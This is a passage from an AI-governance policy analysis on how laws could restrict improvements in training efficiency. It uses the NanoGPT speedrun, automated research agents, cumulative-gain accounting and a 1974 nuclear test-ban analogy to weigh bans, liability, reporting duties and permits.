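Researchers do run such tests on small models. *TopoSHAP* (2026) covers all 64 combinations of six components that determine which parts of a network exchange information, in 12 experimental settings with three seeds, for a total of 2,304 training runs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) covers all 256 combinations of eight groups of arithmetic problems, with three seeds. Some pairs of groups switched between helping and hindering each other as training continued, so even the direction of an interaction measured in a short test may be wrong.

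Testing every combination of techniques takes too much compute for large models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) combined eight methods into ScaleRL, a recipe for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They tested each method by removing it from the full recipe, in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Testing all 256 combinations at that scale would take about 4 million GPU-hours, ten times as much as their whole study, even with one run per combination.

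Methods that use less compute lose information. Switching off components in a model that is already trained avoids retraining, but in *TopoSHAP* the resulting Shapley values had a correlation of only 0.23 with those from separately trained models. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (2026) describes adding five components one after another and then removing them, which tests at most 10 of the 32 combinations. Several components that had helped earlier prototypes no longer helped.

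Sometimes researchers can't separate the contributions of the parts. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained a model entirely on artificial examples to make predictions from tables of data. They had little experimental feedback while developing the program that generates these examples, because testing its many options separately was impractical. Replacing the program with an older generator made the model substantially worse. This comparison shows that the program as a whole matters, but it doesn't show which of its parts do.

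Even a single pair is expensive to test properly. An agency needs four configurations: the baseline, each technique alone, and both together. *AF-Muon* (2026) uses this design to separate the effects of two changes to an optimizer. The interaction is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

with v again the logarithm of the gain. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies a similar measure to the information given to models that control robots. A positive result means the techniques help each other, and a negative one means they overlap or interfere. Because all four results contain noise, an agency needs twice as many runs per configuration as in an ordinary comparison of the same precision. A test that took 4 runs of each of two methods would take about 8 runs of each of four configurations, or 32 in total.

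Every configuration needs its own tuning too. Kim and colleagues first built ensembles with the best settings for a single model and estimated that the loss would level off at 3.34 nats as they added more models. Tuning the settings for large ensembles lowered the estimated limit to 3.27 nats.

### Restricting components or combinations

Judging each component by the effect of removing it would restrict both A and B, but it would also restrict many indispensable methods that nobody considers dangerous. In Qiu's longer experiment, the model at the higher learning rate did not train without the gate, so the gate's gain is undefined under this test. The same would be true of any part that a recipe can't work without, so the law would need to exempt everything already in the baseline.

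Restricting the combination would be simpler, because the agency wouldn't have to divide the gain. It would compare the complete recipe with the public baseline, find a gain of 2.0 and restrict the use of A and B together, while leaving each lawful by itself. Shapley values could still help governments see which kinds of research contribute most, since an error there wouldn't make anybody's work illegal.

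The agency would still have to find the dangerous combinations. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations contains 630 possible pairs and 7,140 possible groups of three. The agency could test only the most plausible ones, such as a new optimizer with each of the main architectures. It should also test new methods alongside recent ones that seemed useless, because a method that works only in combination would show no gain until somebody discovered the other method it needs.

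Publishing a list of restricted combinations would help researchers avoid them, but it would also tell anyone with hidden chips what to try. Answering questions about specific combinations confidentially would be safer, and the MIRI agreement already gives this role to its Research Controls division. Even a confidential answer would reveal something to the person asking, so the agency should require a concrete research plan.

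### Old techniques that later become powerful

A technique can be invented years before others it depends on. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture of experts to 1991, but its use in modern language models depended on later techniques for spreading the experts across many chips. It may also have depended on ways of balancing work between the experts, although researchers dispute whether those are necessary. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts now has a gain of 7 to 11, while Gundlach's team used an estimate of 2.

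A removal test would attribute much of that gain to the researchers of 1991, who could hardly have foreseen large language models. Restricting their work now would achieve little, since a government can't withdraw an idea that has been public for decades. Crediting the whole gain to the last missing technique would shift the blame to whoever worked out how to spread experts across chips, who may have had another use in mind.

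If the law restricts combinations, neither inventor has to be blamed for the gain. Publishing each part remains lawful, and the restriction applies to anyone who combines the parts after the rule takes effect. Publishing the last part with instructions for combining it with the others effectively publishes the combination, so the law should restrict that too.

### Researchers who only assemble known parts

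Khatri and colleagues say that they built ScaleRL by combining existing methods rather than inventing new ones. In their comparison, it learned more efficiently and reached a higher final success rate than recipes used by DeepSeek and three other AI developers. A law that restricted only new techniques would exempt this work, even though anyone who copies the recipe gets the whole improvement without repeating the experiments behind it.

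One borrowed component had a particularly large effect. Researchers at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had found that small rounding differences between the programs that generate answers and those that train the model could disrupt learning. They fixed this by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues added the fix to a simpler recipe, its estimated maximum success rate rose from 52% to 61%. Without the fix, no amount of compute would get the simpler recipe to 60%, so the fix has no finite compute-equivalent gain at that level.

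The limit for the complete ScaleRL recipe was also 61%. The two estimates come from runs of different lengths, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the other components mainly affected how quickly the model learned. Once a yearly update had included the precision fix in the baseline, adding the other components might produce only a modest measured gain.

Exempting combinations of existing methods altogether would leave a large loophole, but restricting every new combination would cover most engineering. Two lawful methods with gains of 1.2 and 1.3 give 1.56 together even if they don't interact. If gains above 1.5 were monitored and gains above 2 were banned, the engineers would have to report this combination but could keep using it. A combination with a gain above 2 should be banned even if every part of it is on the agency's list of approved methods, because approval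 of the parts is weak evidence of what they can do together.

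## What happens when many small gains add up?

Under a threshold of 1.5, three separate results with gains of 1.45 would each be legal. If the gains multiply, they make training 3.05 times as efficient, slightly more than a year of progress at the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated. The combined gain may be smaller than the product if the methods overlap, but even two such gains could far exceed the threshold. It would take 9 gains of 1.45, 32 gains of 1.1, or about 300 gains of 1.01 to use up a twentyfold safety margin.

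### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* requires contestants to use eight H100s and reach a loss of 3.28 nats on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They can change the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size, but not the data. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, whose reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model reached about that loss in 45 minutes.

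Because the loss varies between runs, contestants have to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that their average loss is 3.28 or lower. A later copy of the rules, Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, waives this requirement for changes that speed up the software without touching the machine learning. Neither version sets a minimum for the time saved, so even a tiny improvement counts as a record. The later copy lists 23 records up to May 2025, including these:

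| Record | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | Four changes to the model | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch, the training software | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 12 | Faster attention over longer texts | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |
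| 18 | Lower limit on the model's output values | 3.57 | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| 23 | Chips compute and communicate at the same time | 2.990 | 2.979 | 1.004 |

None of the 22 improvements on the original time sped up training by a factor of 1.5 or more, yet together they made it about 15 times as fast. A threshold of 1.1 would have restricted nine of them, but the gains from the other 13 still multiply to a 1.9-fold speedup.

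By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average record was only 4.6% faster than the one before it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a period in 2025 when the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and notes that contributors had not yet published many of the changes outside the project's code. A regulator who looked only at research papers would have missed those changes.

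Recent gains are very small. In May 2026, three Yale students cut the training time from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, a gain of 1.007 times. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that they tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training worse. The one that worked lets each part of the attention layer learn how much redundant information to remove from its output. Over ten runs, the average loss was 3.27865, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats. These runs are enough to show that the model reached the target, but comparing its loss directly with the previous recipe's is inconclusive. The evidence for the gain is that the new recipe reached the target in 30 fewer steps, while the old one missed it when the students shortened its training by the same amount.

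### How much of the 31-fold gain would count?

The speedrun measures time and a law would probably measure FLOP, but the difference matters less than one might expect. By early 2025, training was 15 times as fast as in Karpathy's version and used about one-fourteenth as much text, so contestants saved time mostly by training on less data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, estimates that improvements unrelated to FLOP sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. The post relied on AI models to reconstruct the FLOP counts, but its estimate agrees with the contest's own figures.

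The choice of baseline matters much more. Karpathy's version omitted many methods already published by other researchers, and the early contestants mostly added them. METR's analysis, done with help from an AI model, classified each record by the source of its main idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a gain of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work gave 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6. If the baseline had already included the imported methods, the contest's total gain would have been between 1.6 and 4.8, depending on how many of the adaptations counted as new. The lower figure, after nearly two years of work by 36 people, is barely above a threshold of 1.5.

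METR's classification also suggests that small gains don't depend on rare insights. Contributions that METR considered shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or switching to a new software library, account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. But the records include only successes, so they provide little evidence of how much work went into finding them.

Many of the gains carried over to larger models. In January 2025, Jordan applied the small model's recipe to a model with 350 million parameters and cut its training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. This was a 12-fold gain in a single record, compared with the 15-fold gain the small model had reached by then. An earlier version of the recipe, which was at least 3.4 times as fast as the original on the small model, cut the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of 2.5. Jordan expects some of the methods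 to fail at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. However, Chinese developers have used Muon to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

A law that judged only individual techniques, with a threshold of 1.5, would allow the 12-fold record, because Jordan assembled it from improvements that would each have been legal. Testing the complete recipe against a fixed baseline would show that the combined gain exceeds the threshold.

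### Small improvements from AI agents

In 2026, Karpathy started a project called autoresearch, in which an AI agent changed the training code for nanochat, his small open-source language model, and kept changes that lowered the loss. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, whose benefits added up.

The agent worked on a 12-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records that the changes also helped a 24-layer model, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is a 1.12-fold gain, or an average of about 0.6% for each of the 20 changes. It may be a slight underestimate, because the new model scored well above the target and Karpathy chose not to shorten its training further. An agency would struggle to detect most of the 20 changes if it tested them separately,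 but it could measure their combined effect.

Other agents have found gains of similar size:

- Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, they made about 10,000 runs and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990, a gain of 1.02.
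- Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's system improved on the best previous result in a nanochat contest with a fixed compute budget. It reached the same loss 1.3 times as fast.
- METR counts four speedrun records that credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were modest adaptations of known ideas, though one agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

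These agents were better at combining methods than at inventing them. When Prime Intellect required new ideas, its agents failed to improve on the baseline. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped, and removing harmful components later saved about 20 steps. In a later test without internet access, Prime Intellect found that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 did far better but still produced no fundamentally new method.

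Whether the ideas are new matters little for a threshold, though. A rule that restricts only large individual gains relies on small ones arriving slowly because each takes a person's time. An agent removes most of that constraint. Prime Intellect's experiment used about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, which are slightly newer than H100s. Sixteen chips, the number the MIRI agreement would let people keep outside monitored facilities, could do that much work in about five weeks.

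Larger laboratories will probably work this way too. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's prediction that "all LLM frontier labs will do this", with groups of agents tuning small models and then testing the most promising ideas on larger ones. He considers the extra complexity at that scale an engineering problem.

An agency could treat everything found in one automated search as a single result. Karpathy's 20 changes would then count as one gain of 1.12, and the operator would be responsible for it. Grouping the changes would also avoid hundreds of separate tests.

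### Accumulation by many groups and splitting by one

The speedrun's contributors broke their work into small steps because the contest rewards every new record, not because they were trying to stay below a legal threshold. Their results also spread to other projects. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun. Gains can therefore accumulate across groups that have never worked together.

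Deliberate splitting differs from independent discovery because one organization knows about the whole method and chooses to divide it. Suppose a laboratory develops a method with a gain of 2.2 and presents it as two methods with gains of 1.48 each. The combined gain is the same as if two unrelated groups had each found one part.

Measured gains alone can't distinguish deliberate splitting from ordinary progress. Jordan contributed to both the fourth and fifth speedrun records, set three days apart in October 2024. Each record's gain was below 1.5, but their combined gain was 1.64. Under a law with a threshold of 1.5, this could have looked like splitting, although it was ordinary progress in a fast-moving contest. An investigator would need other evidence, such as a research plan that covers both parts or messages about the threshold.

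The law therefore has to decide who is liable when results that are legal separately add up to an illegal total:

| Rule | What counts toward the total | Who is liable when the total crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Running total per organization | Every gain the organization finds | The organization |
| Running total for the field | Every lawful gain, whoever finds it | Nobody, but governments lower the compute cap |
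| Look-back period | Only gains from the last year or two | The organization whose latest result crosses the line |
| Joint treatment of related projects | Gains from projects under one plan or one owner | Everyone who knowingly took part |
| Ban on intentional splitting | Work divided in order to avoid the threshold | The people who planned the division |

### A running total for each organization

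Because gains multiply, a running total has to add their logarithms. If an organization finds methods with gains g₁, g₂ and so on, its total is

T = ln g₁ + ln g₂ + …

and it crosses a limit of 1.5 when T exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A gain of 1.45 uses 0.37, so an organization with one such result could add only 3.4% before reaching the limit.

If the limit on the total equals the threshold for a single result, splitting a method brings no advantage, because the parts together use up as much of the allowance as the whole. But ordinary laboratories would reach the limit quickly. Nanochat's training time fell from 3.04 hours to 1.80 in less than six weeks in early 2026, a 1.69-fold gain in total. The largest single gain was 1.36-fold, from switching to a dataset made by Nvidia. If the two thresholds suggested earlier applied to the total, the project would have come under monitoring at 1.5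 but stayed below the ban at 2.

The switch to Nvidia's data also shows how hard it can be to tell when a total has passed the threshold. The switch brought nanochat's total to 1.505, but the new recipe only narrowly matched GPT-2. Three of seven identical runs missed the target, and the average of the seven exceeded it by only about a third of a standard error. A regulator couldn't have established from those runs that the total was above 1.5. The regulator would also have had to decide whether to count the gain as nanochat's own, since it came from using another company's dataset on an outside contributor's recommendation.

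Combining many measurements compounds their errors. If an agency measured each of the speedrun's 76 improvements with an independent error of 1%, the total would have an error of about 9%. But if the same flaw in the test exaggerated every gain by 1%, the total would be too high by a factor of 2.1. An agency should use the running total as a warning, then compare the organization's complete recipe with a fixed baseline before acting. This comparison would also account for overlap between methods.

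Limiting each organization's gain does little to limit the gain of the whole field. Spread evenly over the speedrun's 36 contributors, the 31-fold gain comes to a factor of 1.10 each. The actual contributions were uneven, and many people shared credit for records, but most contributors could probably have stayed below a personal limit of 1.5. The rule would also have to count a company and its subsidiaries and closely controlled partners as one organization. Otherwise, the company could get a new allowance by registering another company.

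### A running total for the field

A total for the whole field would capture this accumulation if the agency measured it against a frozen baseline, since an updated one would drift. But it would be unfair to make the last contributor liable. If the speedrun had crossed a legal limit in May 2026, the Yale students could have been held liable for a 33-fold gain after improving the recipe by 0.7%. Researchers would also have a reason to rush out results before the field used up its allowance, which is contrary to the agreement's purpose.

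Governments would do better to respond by lowering the compute cap. If the best lawful recipe became three times as efficient, dividing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by three would keep the capability of the largest legal models roughly constant. This would fit the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would allow training thresholds to change after it takes effect. But a group with hidden chips would ignore the lower cap, so a field-wide total, like the adjustment in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, could only supplement limits on research.

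### How far back to look

A two-year look-back period would count only the gains an organization made in the past two years. If older gains never stopped counting, the organization's total would grow until even a harmless improvement was illegal, and a regulator would have to keep track of results from decades ago. Because the period is rolling, organizations wouldn't all get a new allowance on the same day, as they would with a baseline that changed every January.

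The length of the period determines how fast efficiency can grow. If the limit is 1.5 and applies to the field as a whole, a twentyfold margin lasts at least about seven years with a one-year period and 15 years with a two-year period. If each organization has its own limit, the margin could run out much sooner.

Progress is too uneven to add up gains over a very short period. Between 4 October 2024 and 16 January 2025, 18 speedrun records cut the time from 31.4 minutes to just under 3, a tenfold gain. From February to May 2025, the gain was only about 1%. A three-month period would have included the tenfold gain at first but excluded it by the summer, when contributors began another series of improvements on top of it. A period of one or two years seems more suitable because it would still include the earlier gains when researchers built on them.

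### Related projects and intentional splitting

A running total removes the need to treat one organization's work jointly, but two organizations could still split a project between them. Article VIII, paragraph 4 of the MIRI agreement covers work split between countries, but the same problem can arise between two companies in one country, or between a company and a university.

Defining which projects are related is difficult. Almost every speedrun record builds on the previous one, so a rule based only on technical dependence would treat the whole contest as a single project with 36 potentially liable participants. A rule based only on shared funding would also be too broad, because one government funder may support hundreds of unrelated laboratories. The agency could require both a technical connection and some form of common direction, such as a joint plan, a contract or the same managers.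 Each participant would be liable only if it knew about the connection, so a laboratory that supplied one component without knowing its purpose would not be liable.

A ban on intentional splitting would cover people the other rules miss, such as the managers who planned the split. US banking law already makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to avoid the reports that banks must file on large ones. A similar offense for research would depend on the purpose of the split, so independent groups would not be liable when their results happened to add up.

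Proving that purpose would often be hard, since researchers have many ordinary reasons to publish in parts. Automated research may make it easier. Prime Intellect's agents kept notes on their ideas, plans and experiments, and the company released them along with logs from about 10,000 runs. Records like these could show whether an organization had a complete method before it divided the work, and a law could require laboratories to keep them throughout the look-back period.

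## What can the law require when the gain is unknown in advance?

A developer can calculate before a training run whether it would exceed a compute cap. Researchers can't predict whether a new method would exceed a threshold on gains, because nobody knows how much it helps until somebody tests it. Testing also produces the working method that governments want to prevent, because a laboratory has to build and tune an optimizer before comparing it with the baseline to show a gain of 2.4.

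Article VIII of the MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues, restricts improvements to training methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities". A court could take "would" to mean what the researchers expected or what the method actually does. Purpose matters in only one part of the article, which covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits on compute.

Governments have four main options. They could ban work that researchers expect to exceed the threshold, or impose liability on anyone whose work does exceed it, whatever they expected. They could also require researchers to stop and report once they see such a result, or require permission before certain kinds of experiment begin.

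### Banning work by its expected gain

Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas, each with a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. On average, one of them will exceed it. If the law bans only work that is "more likely than not" to exceed the threshold, the laboratory may test all 20. If the law bans work with "any reasonable possibility" of exceeding it, and a court considers 5% a reasonable possibility, the laboratory may test none, even though on average 19 of the ideas would not exceed the threshold.

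The result under the first standard changes if the court considers the whole program. The chance that at least one idea exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the program is more likely than not to produce a restricted method even though no single idea is. The laboratory could avoid the restriction by splitting the program into two sets of ten ideas, each with only a 40% chance. The choice of unit matters even more for automated research. If each change to a training program has one chance in a thousand of exceeding the threshold, a search through 700 changes, as many as Karpathy's agent tried in two days, has about an even chance of finding one that does.

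Drafters could choose a probability between the two standards by deciding how many harmless ideas they would give up to stop one restricted method. If they would give up nine, the law should ban ideas with at least a 10% chance of yielding a restricted method, and the laboratory may test all 20. If they would give up 30, the cutoff is about 3%, and the laboratory may test none.

The 2024 rules for US oversight of pathogen research set an intermediate standard by asking what results researchers could have "reasonably anticipated". A new policy replaced those rules in July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, a federal health agency. The new policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed danger (United States Government, 2026), and agencies have until January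 2027 to issue guidance on applying it.

The probability also changes as work proceeds. Suppose a small pilot experiment gives a positive result for 90% of the ideas that would exceed the threshold and 10% of those that wouldn't. If an idea starts with a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, that chance rises to 32% after one positive pilot and to 81% after a second, independent one. Under the "more likely than not" standard, the ban would begin to apply after the second pilot, when the researchers already have good reason to think the method works, so in practice it would act more like a duty to stop the research than a ban on starting it.

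### Liability for the result

If governments penalized every result above the threshold, whatever the researchers had expected, nobody would have to estimate probabilities in court. If an idea had a 5% chance of incurring a $10 million fine, a laboratory would add $500,000 to the idea's expected cost and drop it if it was no longer worth pursuing. It makes sense for the laboratory to make this estimate, since it usually knows more about its ideas than any official does. The rule would also cover methods from unexpected places, such as byte-pair encoding, which translation researchers adapted to split text into tokens.

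Strict liability is harder to defend as fair. Two laboratories could take the same care over ideas with the same 5% chance of exceeding the permitted gain, and only the one whose idea exceeded it would be liable. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on an online forum, notes that product liability and export controls already impose liability without regard to intent, and argues that a ban on human-level AI should do the same.

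The post calls for liability for risky states that come before the harm, and it criticizes bans defined by their outcome because they take effect too late. A compute-equivalent gain is an early warning of a dangerous model, since a laboratory can measure it in a small run long before anyone trains such a model. But the gain is also the outcome of the research, so a ban defined by it would take effect only once the method exists and other people can copy it.

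Liability for results also discourages researchers from reporting what they find. Suppose a laboratory discovers a method with a gain of 3, and inspectors would have a 10% chance of finding out if the laboratory didn't report it. If reporting the method costs $10 million, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $100 million before reporting is cheaper. The method's commercial value would raise that figure further. Laboratories would also have a reason not to measure promising methods. If reporting were free, even a moderate penalty for concealment would give them some reason to report.

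### Stopping, reporting and containing

Article IX of the MIRI agreement requires each country to set up "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" that qualify as restricted research, and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. It includes no duty for researchers to report, no deadline for reporting, and no protection from punishment for those who report promptly. The article requires penalties proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter, and it includes no exception for accidental discoveries.

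Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing containment procedures from the US Department of Energy's incident reporting system and from government instructions for handling classified information that has spilled onto the wrong computers. The new US pathogen policy is more specific about what researchers must do. If at any time work may meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognize and report an unanticipated result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A similar penalty would do little to deter an AI company that takes no government grants, so an AI agreement would need fines or other sanctions.

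The duty to stop needs a measurable trigger, which should be lower than the threshold because results vary by chance. Suppose a laboratory runs the baseline and a new method once each at a loss of 3.0, and losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. With the original Chinchilla constants, a method with a true gain of 2 would have a measured gain below 1.7 only 1% to 2% of the time. If the threshold is 2, the law could therefore require researchers to stop at a measured gain of 1.7, which is a drop in loss of about 0.10 nats. Engineers could program an automated search to halt after any run with a drop that large.

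A trigger based on small runs would still miss methods that help only at large scale, such as the Chinchilla correction, and would be unreliable for badly tuned methods. Researchers should therefore also have to stop if their own extrapolation predicts a gain above the threshold at the reference compute.

After stopping, the laboratory would lock the code and the experiment logs, list everyone who had seen them, and hold back any publication. It should not run further experiments to measure the gain more precisely, because a more precise measurement would also be a better demonstration of the method. The agency would decide whether anyone should measure the gain again, and who should do it.

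Requiring a team to stop after a promising small run can still help, even though the researchers can't forget what they have learned, because such a result is much less useful than a finished method. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then scale poorly. A team that has to stop early doesn't find out whether its idea would scale, and it has no tuned settings to pass on.

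US law has precedents for imposing secrecy after a discovery is made. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen arrives at it by accident. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose, publish or even use their own inventions. Inventors can be placed under a secrecy order without being accused of wrongdoing, which makes these orders a good model for containing an accidental discovery.

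A duty to stop is fair because it requires researchers to respond only to what they have seen, but it deters very little. A laboratory that wanted to find restricted methods could test all 20 ideas, report the one that worked, and still have employees who know roughly how it works.

### Permission before the experiment

Governments could instead require permission for a class of experiments that anyone can identify beforehand, such as every experiment that uses more than 10¹⁹ FLOP and changes how a general-purpose model learns. Researchers would know whether they needed permission, and an inspector could find a violation without measuring any gain.

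Defining a class of experiments that need review brings back the topic lists and size limits that an effect-based definition was supposed to replace, with the same gaps. A threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP would have covered the experiments behind the transformer, but a threshold of 10²⁰ would have missed them. The gaps matter less here because experiments in the class need only a review, so drafters can make the class broad without banning everything in it. They can also keep the measured gain as the test for what researchers may use or publish afterward.

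Scher proposes that high-risk organizations and researchers register their plans with the authorities, who would screen them for restricted research. He expects the main benefit to be fewer accidental violations. Registration would also reduce plausible deniability. If restricted research still took place, either the authorities had wrongly cleared it or someone had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation.

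Scher concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. If reviewers can't tell which of the 20 ideas will succeed, they would have to approve all of them, reject all of them or guess. They could do better by limiting the total risk of a program. If a permit allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, the laboratory could test two of its ideas, which together have a 9.75% chance of doing so.

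Registered predictions would also help the agency judge whether a laboratory's estimates were honest. If 20 ideas each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability that five or more would do so would be about 0.3%. A laboratory that predicted 5% for each and saw five exceed the threshold was either badly mistaken or understating the chances to get its plans approved. The agency could learn this only after several restricted methods existed, but it could then require more caution from that laboratory.

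Slow review is another difficulty. Scher notes that US institutions review studies on human subjects much more slowly than an automated system could. The independent body that will review pathogen research is supposed to take no more than 90 days where practicable. If each review took 90 days, a laboratory that submitted 20 ideas one after another would wait almost five years, and reviewing each change in an automated search would be impractical. A permit would have to cover the whole search and specify which code the agent may change, how much compute it may use, and what drop in loss requires it to stop.

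The following table applies each rule to the 20 ideas, assuming that the laboratory obeys.

| Rule | Ideas tested | Restricted methods found, on average | Who could face a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban if "more likely than not" | 20 | 1 | Nobody |
| Ban if "any reasonable possibility" | 0 | 0 | Anyone who tests an idea |
| Liability for the result | Up to 20 | Up to 1 | The team that finds it |
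| Duty to stop, report and contain | 20 | 1, in rough form | Anyone who continues or hides it |
| Permission with a 10% limit on total risk | 2 | 0.1 | Anyone who tests without permission |

Combining a permit requirement with a duty to stop seems the best choice, because the permit limits the number of accidents and the duty to stop limits the damage from each one.

### How a nuclear treaty handled uncertain yields

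The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1974, when they agreed to limit the yield of underground nuclear weapon tests. The treaty text, in Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, makes no allowance for error. Article I prohibits any test "having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons". But weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly, so a test planned within the limit might exceed it.

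According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet negotiators raised the idea of an understanding about mistakes. The two sides agreed not to treat one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

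In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a 1976 memorandum, Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the understanding "too loose". He warned that it could cause serious difficulties in monitoring compliance and asked for considerably tighter criteria. The government kept the understanding anyway. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, told the US ambassador to confirm it with the Soviets without committing to any particular size of breach, so "slight" never had a numerical definition. Scowcroft called for measures to make breaches less likely, but he also confirmed that the United States would test weapons designed for yields of up to 150 kilotons. A weapon designed for exactly 150 kilotons would have broken the limit half the time if it was equally likely to exceed or fall short of its design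 yield.

Arguments about compliance followed. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) alleged Soviet violations, though its publisher, the conservative Heritage Foundation, was a critic of the treaty. The treaty didn't enter into force until December 1990, after the two countries had negotiated stricter verification.

Some of the treaty's methods would suit a research agreement. Its protocol required each country to share the yields of two tests, past or new, from each geologically distinct testing area, so the other could calibrate its seismic instruments. The yields had to be as close as possible to the limit and at least a tenth of it. A research agency could similarly calibrate its measurements with techniques whose gains are well known, including some close to the threshold.

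The verification rules of 1990 depended on a test's planned yield. Inspectors could visit the site if the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, and could measure the yield more directly if it was above 50. These thresholds were far below the limit, so inspectors could probably still monitor a powerful test even if its planned yield was too low. A research agreement could likewise require monitoring for any project with a predicted gain above, say, 1.3, while its ban applied to measured gains above 2.

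The analogy is weaker for large surprises. Weapon designers aimed for a particular yield, but researchers testing a new idea often can't predict whether its gain will be 0.9 or 3. A weapons test that accidentally reaches 160 kilotons is also over in an instant, while anyone who learns a method with an unexpected gain of 3 can keep using it. It would make sense to tolerate a slight breach, such as a gain of 2.1 under a threshold of 2, but an accidental gain of 5 would need containment even if nobody was to blame.

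### Fair notice

People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. The MIRI agreement doesn't allow this because it leaves "dramatically" undefined. A numerical threshold with a published baseline would define the term, but a researcher about to try a new idea still wouldn't know whether its gain would exceed the threshold.

Other laws have precise limits that people break by accident. A truck driver can commit an offense by carrying too heavy a load without knowing the weight, but the driver could have weighed the truck before leaving. A researcher can't measure a gain without doing the experiment, so the only sure way to obey would be to avoid the field.

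Supporters of a strict rule could reply that they want researchers to avoid the field, and that anyone who chooses to work near the boundary accepts the risk. This argument is reasonable for a laboratory trying to halve the cost of training general-purpose models, but much weaker for an engineer trying to make a medical model cheaper to train, whose method might happen to work on other models.

Scientists have already objected that the pathogen policy is worded too broadly for researchers to judge beforehand whether an experiment would break the rules, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favored tighter control of high-risk pathogen research, warns that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict.

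Unclear rules can also weaken deterrence. Scher guesses that criminalizing specified categories of research would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Part of the reason is that most people and companies obey the law, but they can do so only if they can tell what it requires. A duty to register a plan is therefore likely to get better compliance than a duty to avoid a capability gain they cannot predict.

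### What should count as a crime?

US criminal law commonly distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly, and negligently. The choice among these would change what happens to the 20 ideas.

If purpose is enough, a laboratory that sets out to exceed the threshold commits an offense with its first experiment, however small the chance of success. The law can then cover deliberate projects without estimating that chance. But companies have lawful reasons to reduce training costs and could claim to be looking for a gain of 1.3. Research plans and internal messages would sometimes show otherwise, and a registered plan would make it harder for a company to change its story later.

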